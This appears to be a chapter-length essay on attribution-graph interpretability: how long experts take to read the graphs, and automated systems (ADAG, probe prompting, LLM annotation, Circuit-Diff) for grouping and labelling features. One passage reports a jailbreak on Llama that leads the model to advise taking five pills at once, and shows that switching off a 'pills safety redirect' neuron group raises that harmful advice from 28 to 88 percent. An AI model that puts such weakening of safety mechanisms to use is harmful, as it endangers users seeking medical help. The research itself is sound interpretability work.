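An investigator who has only days to explain an incident needs to know how long a graph takes to read. Lindsey and colleagues write that when their method works, a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within one to two hours. Validation can take longer. When Anthropic announced the work, it gave a figure of a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

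These figures are compatible because they cover different amounts of work. An experienced reader can form a first hypothesis in ten minutes, and can label and group the features that matter in an hour or two. Running interventions as well easily brings the total to a few hours. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite about two hours per prompt for an experienced reader. All of these figures are users' impressions rather than the results of a timing study.

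The one-to-two-hour figure also leaves out the graphs that didn't work. Suppose a successful graph takes t hours, a failed one takes f hours, and a share p of graphs succeed. The average time spent for each success is then

time per success = t + f · (1 − p) / p

If a successful graph takes 1.5 hours to read and one graph in four succeeds, an expert spends an average of 2 hours per success when failures can be abandoned after ten minutes, and 6 hours when failures take as long as successes.

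Lindsey and colleagues compare the few hours their method takes per graph with starting a research project from scratch, which takes far longer. A few hours per graph is still a lot for anyone who wants to check hundreds of answers, and few people can do the work because the interface takes some time to learn.

### Why reading takes so long

Pruning still leaves far more than a person can take in at once. At the pruning level that Ameisen and colleagues typically use, a graph that starts with 10 million edges keeps about 20,000. Hundreds of nodes often remain. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) worked with graphs of Gemma-2-2B that had about 585 features after moderate pruning.

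At one minute per feature, reading all 585 would take almost ten hours. Instead, experienced readers often start at the output and work backwards. In a hand-annotated Gemma graph for the Dallas question on the website Neuronpedia, people grouped only 21 features, while Birardi and Paulo's graph for the same prompt has 1,182 features.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the raw graph data wasn't much use without an interactive interface, and they count theirs among their most important contributions. But they still grouped features by hand because none of the clustering methods they had tried was sufficient.

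Three systems published in 2026 automate the grouping, each using a different kind of evidence. ADAG uses each neuron's causes and effects, probe prompting uses responses to extra prompts, and Patel and colleagues' system uses written descriptions.

### Grouping by cause and effect

ADAG, by Arora and colleagues, traces circuits through a model's own neurons, though its later steps would also work with transcoder features. It starts with a set of related prompts, such as questions about state capitals, and calculates an attribution profile for each neuron on each prompt. The profile consists of two lists:

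input attribution of token i = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i

output contribution to answer j = m · ∂z_j/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation, x_i is the vector representing token i, and z_j is the model's raw score for answer j. The derivative ∂m/∂x_i measures how much the activation would change if that vector changed slightly. The first list shows which words of the prompt activated the neuron, and the second shows which answers the neuron made more or less likely.

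ADAG then compares pairs of neurons. It measures how similar their input lists are and how similar their output lists are, replaces any negative value with zero, and combines the two results, a and b:

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons therefore count as similar only if they respond to the same words and have similar effects on the answer. ADAG averages this similarity over all the prompts where both neurons appear. It then applies spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links in a network and divides the network where the links are weak.

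On the capitals questions, at most 0.1 percent of the pairs of neurons within a group had completely opposite effects on the answer, compared with 10 to 14 percent for a standard clustering method. However, the groups weren't very distinct. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high for compact, well-separated groups, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. Many neurons probably lie near a border between groups, which would make a group's exact membership less meaningful.

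ADAG uses language models in two roles to describe a group. An explainer receives the prompts with the group's scores and proposes several descriptions. A simulator receives only a description and the prompts, and predicts the scores. ADAG keeps the description whose predicted scores correlate best with the true scores.

Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with a human expert's descriptions of eight groups from the Dallas circuit. People had formed the groups by hand, so the comparison tested the descriptions but not the automatic grouping. The table gives the average correlations.

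| What the description covers | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The words that activate the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| The group's effect on the answer | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The language model had an advantage because it wrote 20 descriptions for each group and the researchers counted only the best one. In a separate test, its scores rose substantially when it made 20 attempts instead of 5. An expert scored on the best of 20 descriptions would probably have done better too.

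The researchers then ran the whole system with 64 groups on the capitals questions. Llama 3.1 8B normally answers the Dallas question with "Austin" 96.5 percent of the time. Switching off a group that ADAG had named "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7 percent. Switching off the group named "capital city first token" made "Texas" the model's top answer. Both results agree with the earlier manual analysis.

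The researchers also tried ADAG on a jailbreak that nobody had yet explained with a graph. In the prompt, a user in a hurry has five pills left and can't remember which to take next, and Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. Llama gave harmful advice in 28 percent of its answers. When the researchers switched off a group of 13 neurons named "pills safety redirect", the rate rose to 88 percent. Doubling the activations of another group, which responds to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint, raised it to 90 percent. The researchers got these useful leads without labelling any neurons by hand.

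Some of the labels are misleading, though. Switching off the group "urgent medication reminders" eliminated the harmful advice, but the researchers think this group handles instruction-following in general. In the larger model Qwen3 32B, switching off "Sacramento S-capitals" cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100 percent to 1 percent. Arora and colleagues describe it as a broad group for capitals, although its name suggests a narrower one.

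### Grouping by test prompts

Birardi and Paulo's probe prompting analyzes transcoder features without producing free-form descriptions. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short variations, called probes. For the Dallas question, these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The program measures each feature's activity on every token of every probe.

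The program labels one feature "Say (capital)" because, on the probes, it is also active on "the" and "as" just before "capital". Without the probes, the feature might seem to represent "is", the word on which it is most active in the Dallas question.

The rules apply in a fixed order, and the first match decides the feature's role:

- If the feature is most active on the same word in at least 80 percent of the probes, and has no other peak, it represents that word.
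- If it sits in layer 7 or later and is most active on function words such as "is" or "the", it promotes a nearby content word. The program looks up to seven tokens away to find it.
- If its activity is spread widely over the probe, it represents a relationship.
- Most remaining features represent a concept.

Features with the same role and name form a group. On the Dallas graph, the program placed 458 features in eight groups and scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. The hand-annotated graph has 21 features in five groups and scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement. The automatic version accounts for more of the calculation, as expected with more than 20 times as many features.

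For a more demanding test, Birardi and Paulo swapped concepts. They suppressed the groups for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether Gemma named the second state's capital. As a control, they repeated the swap with randomly chosen features, using the same number from each layer. In a second control, they used the features with the most influence on the output, regardless of their labels. They ran the same test on three other subjects.

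| Question | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a U.S. state | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The controls make this good evidence that the groups capture something about the concepts they are named after. Birardi and Paulo also let the model's attention change in response, so their procedure guaranteed fewer of the effects than the Haiku interventions did.

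The success rates are best-case figures because, for each swap, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups, counted the best result, and searched for a better strength if none worked. When they always used the state and capital groups at the default strength, 43.6 percent of the capital swaps succeeded. The random features also had several attempts, so the extra attempts don't explain the gap between the methods.

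The human groups did about as well as the automatic ones. In 49 swaps that aimed to make Gemma answer "Austin", the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the human groups 38 times. This comparison is limited because people had annotated only the Dallas graph, and the program made the groups for the other 49 states in both cases.

A failed swap shows how a label can still be wrong. Birardi and Paulo tried to change Gemma's answer from the founder of the company behind Windows to the founder of Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, using only the groups labelled as representing the company. Gemma produced "Rift", an Oculus headset, and carried on as if describing a product. The researchers conclude that these groups represent products rather than companies, which the labels alone would not have revealed.

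### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues asked how well the simplest approach would work. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, reads five passages that activate a feature, along with the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and writes a description of up to 35 words. The same model then groups the descriptions in three phases:

1. It reads the 50 most influential features, proposes groups and names them. It can leave features out if they seem irrelevant.
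2. It reads the other features in batches of 50 and either adds each one to a group or leaves it out. It can create a new group, but only rarely does.
3. It reviews the result, merges groups that mean the same thing, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

The model receives the prompt and the three most likely answers, but not the graph's edges or each feature's layer and position. It therefore groups features without information about how they are connected.

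Patel and colleagues compared the result with 15 human-annotated graphs. In a test called feature detection, a language model gets the description of a group and has to pick the one feature out of ten that belongs to the group. In text detection, it has to pick the five passages out of ten that activate the group's features.

| Groups | Average number of features grouped | Feature detection | Text detection |
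|---|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 48.5 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automatic, all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automatic groups score much better on feature detection, a test that favours them. The program forms groups by comparing written descriptions, and in feature detection a language model matches the same kind of descriptions. A person might group two features because they have similar connections, and would lose points if the features' descriptions differed. Text detection uses the original passages instead, and on that test the human groups score about the same as automatic groups of similar size.

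The score of 93.4 percent is probably also due to how easy the nine wrong options are to rule out. They are features that nobody placed in a group, and once the program has sorted the entire graph, most features related to the prompt already belong to one.

For the capitals test, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about U.S. states and half about other countries. In 97 cases, the program produced a group of features for the state or country that the question left unnamed. In two of the other three, it missed features that were present, and in the third the pruned graph had no such features. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

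This is better evidence for the two-step route than another hand-drawn Dallas diagram, since it covers 100 questions and includes the failures. But it doesn't show that the program would find a step nobody expected. Patel and colleagues instruct the model to keep intermediate reasoning steps in group names and to prefer labels such as "say California" to "say a place", and they give neighbouring states as an example of information worth keeping. So the instructions suit questions of this kind unusually well.

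The program was less successful with raw neurons. On the same 100 questions, it placed 60 percent of transcoder features in groups, but only 22 percent of neurons. For a question about Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the features but none among the neurons. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't represent a clean concept, which conflicts with Cammarata's claim that most do. Short descriptions based on five passages may instead suit features better than neurons.

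### The cost of 1,000 graphs

The automatic systems differ from expert reading most clearly in price.

| Method | One graph | 1,000 graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reading | 1–2 hours | 1,000–2,000 hours |
| Patel and colleagues, 40–80 features per graph | About $0.05 | About $50 |
| Patel and colleagues, about 585 features per graph | About $0.60 | About $600 |
| Birardi and Paulo | 14–24 minutes on one processor | 233–400 processor hours |

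An expert working 40 hours a week would need 25 to 50 weeks. At $50 an hour, this would cost $50,000 to $100,000, or 80 to 2,000 times the price of the language model.

Comparing the expert's time with the program's isn't quite fair, because the expert does more. After one or two hours, a person has followed the important paths and formed a view of how the model reached its answer. The program produces a labelled graph that someone still has to interpret. If that took ten minutes per graph, 1,000 graphs would need another 167 hours. That is much less than 1,000 hours, but still about four weeks of work.

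Graphs can take very little compute to produce. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 two-number sums in about six hours on four processors, or less than 9 seconds of processor time per sum. For short prompts like these, the bottleneck is now almost entirely reading the graphs.

### A survey of Wikipedia sentences

Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, then rated each annotated graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria, such as whether it contained a hidden intermediate concept or an unexpected mechanism. The researchers used the ratings to choose ten graphs for human review and found two of them interesting.

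One sentence was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". The graph contained groups for rivers, although the sentence doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which they see as a sign of planning. But the model may simply have recognised the subject without planning the word "River", since roads often follow rivers and "North Fork" is a common river name. Intervening on the river features could help decide between the two explanations.

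In the other sentence, the film *La Maison en Petits Cubes* "won the Academy Award for Best", and Gemma continued with "Animated". The graph had separate groups for animation, documentaries and movies, which suggests that the model was promoting several award categories at once.

The survey found two interesting graphs out of 1,000, but it can't show how common such graphs are because nobody reviewed the 990 that were rejected. The true share could be anything from 0.2 percent, if none of the 990 were interesting, to 99.2 percent, if all of them were. Reviewing a random 100 of the rejected graphs would narrow this range considerably. If none of those 100 were interesting, the researchers could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent of the rejected graphs were.

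The judge's instructions also influence what the survey can find. Most of the criteria come with examples from the Haiku paper, including the hidden "Texas" step, the parallel routes in addition and the features shared across languages, so GPT-5.4 will tend to favour graphs that resemble the published successes. A fifth criterion covers any other notable structure, which leaves some room for unexpected findings.

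The 1,000 sentences aren't typical of Wikipedia either. Patel and colleagues kept only places where Gemma's top prediction was correct and had a probability of at most 80 percent. They also excluded common function words, punctuation and short word fragments. Only a few percent of the candidates passed. These rules make sense for finding interesting graphs, but they remove all the model's mistakes, which matter most to someone investigating a failure.

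Still, the survey makes one important improvement on the Haiku study, which is that the researchers chose the sentences by stated rules, without first checking whether the graphs were readable. With a different final step, researchers could use the same 1,000 graphs to estimate frequencies. For example, they could first define an intermediate concept, then take a random sample of the graphs and count how many contain one that affects the answer when suppressed.

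### Decisions that people still make

Automation removes many small decisions about individual features and replaces them with a few general ones.

| System | What people still decide |
|---|---|
| ADAG | What makes a good group, and how many to form: 64 for capitals, 20 for the jailbreak and 256 for addition |
| Probe prompting | The four roles, the thresholds and a list of 87 English function words |
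| Patel and colleagues' program | The pruning level and several pages of instructions on what makes a useful group |

General rules make mistakes easier to find and correct. When Birardi and Paulo ran their program on a French prompt, the results were incoherent because the list of function words was English. They fixed the grouping by adding French words. A bad group in a hand-made diagram would be much harder to trace to its cause.

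But the rules also reflect the preferences of the people who wrote them. Birardi and Paulo refined their thresholds on a few pilot circuits and didn't measure how much the results depend on the exact values. Arora and colleagues ran their addition test with 256 groups and their jailbreak test with 20. Fewer groups would presumably have erased some of the distinctions they report.

A harder problem is that language models often both write the labels and score them. Friedman and Song (2026) raise this point about ADAG in *Circuit-Diff*. In Patel and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini described the features, grouped them and served as the main judge. If it tends to overlook some distinction, it can omit it from a label and then still give that label a top score.

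Patel and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The automatic groups kept their lead on feature detection, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5 mini giving its own work higher scores. On text detection, the human groups scored slightly higher with both models than the automatic groups from the full graph. Using another company's model is a sensible check, but it can't reveal a weakness that all the models share.

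Groups that score well can still explain little, as the results on addition show. Patel and colleagues ran their program on about 200 sums and got 1,885 groups. When a language model sorted the group names by type, only 12, less than 1 percent, described any part of a method for adding. About two thirds referred to tokens in the prompt, such as particular digits or the plus sign, and most of the rest only promoted a number. Others had labels like "year digits" and "digits and currency".

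In a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87 percent on feature detection, higher than the human groups in the main comparison. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything important. For example, a group for the digit 4 can be perfectly consistent without explaining anything about addition.

The program may not be the only cause of this failure. The two routes it failed to show are known from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Gemma-2-2B is much smaller and could add differently. But Ameisen and colleagues found that hand labels based on text passages were also wrong on addition, so the passages are probably part of the problem.

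ADAG did better on addition, where it had attribution profiles from all 10,000 sums. For 18 + 24, it found one group active when the total is near 40 or 140 and another active when the total is even. The label for the first group, "sums near 42", is reasonable. The label for the second, "correct even operand sums", is less accurate, because two odd numbers also have an even sum. When the researchers switched off or doubled any one group, Llama's top answer remained 42. The groups look like parts of a method for adding, but this test doesn't show that the model depends on any one of them.

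The difference between the two systems suggests that better evidence, such as results from every sum, may help more than a better writer.

### Changing a fact instead of writing labels

Friedman and Song use no written labels. Their method, Circuit-Diff, changes one fact in a model and looks for the features that change with it. In their main example, they edit Gemma-2-2B's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then draw one graph for the original model and one for the edited model, using the same transcoder and prompt.

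For each feature at each token, they calculate

change = (activation after − activation before) / (larger of the two)

A value of 1 means the feature appeared after the edit, and −1 means it disappeared. On its own, this measure is far too sensitive. Across 500 edits, newly appeared features made up 94 percent of the edited graphs. Friedman and Song therefore also measure how much features change on related prompts whose answers should stay the same, and keep only changes larger than those. This reduces the share to 14 percent.

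The remaining features in the Eiffel Tower example are easy to recognise. One of the features that disappeared is active on text about the Louvre. Those that appeared include features for Rome, Caesar and the legions, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes. Friedman and Song leave readers to judge the features from the passages and promoted tokens, so a person still has to read through a list, but a much shorter one.

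To check whether these features matter, the researchers activated or suppressed them in the unedited model for 24 different edits. Features that had appeared were better at promoting the new answer than an equal number chosen by their influence in the graph. Using the top 5 percent of features raised the model's raw score for the new answer by about 10 points, compared with 6 for those chosen by influence. The method was no better than choosing by influence at suppressing the old answer, and was sometimes worse.

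Editing the model also makes the graph less reliable, mostly on prompts about the edited facts, which are the ones that matter. The transcoder learned to imitate the original model, and the replacement score on these prompts typically fell by about 0.3. Some features appeared after a dozen unrelated edits, so they probably reflect the editing procedure rather than any fact.

Circuit-Diff works best for questions about a known fact. A researcher has to choose what to change before starting, so the method is closer to a targeted test than to the open-ended exploration that Lindsey and colleagues value in graphs. Researchers couldn't have used it to discover rhyme planning, for example, unless they had already thought of an edit that would affect it.

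### From labelling to experiments

Labelling is only part of an expert's work. Lindsey and colleagues expect AI systems to help form and validate hypotheses, and parts of this are already automated. For example, Birardi and Paulo's program carried out 44,596 swaps, using rules to choose the features, the controls and the strength.

Birardi and Paulo also propose an agent that would treat an investigation like a detective game, with a limited number of actions, and use each test result to decide which part of the prompt to examine next. In CHIVE, a language model already edits prompts and measures the results in a similar way, though without graphs. An agent that combined the two approaches could read a graph, think of two explanations that fit it, and run an experiment to distinguish them. For the "6 plus 9" feature, that would have meant testing it on 12 + 13.

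Nearly all the evidence on automation comes from models much smaller than the ones companies now need to investigate. Three of the four studies use Gemma-2-2B, and the largest model in any of them, Qwen3 32B, has 32 billion parameters. This is partly because outsiders don't have access to the weights of Claude models. The software Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) draws graphs of models whose weights are public. Most of the tests also use short factual questions, and several use the same ones about state capitals.

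Anthropic could run any of these systems on the prompts from its Haiku study and compare the resulting groups with its own. A program that had never seen the published diagrams might confirm them, or it might draw different ones that pass the same intervention tests. The researchers would need to fix the settings in advance and use matched random controls, because an agent that can easily try thousands of interventions will eventually find one that appears to support almost any explanation.
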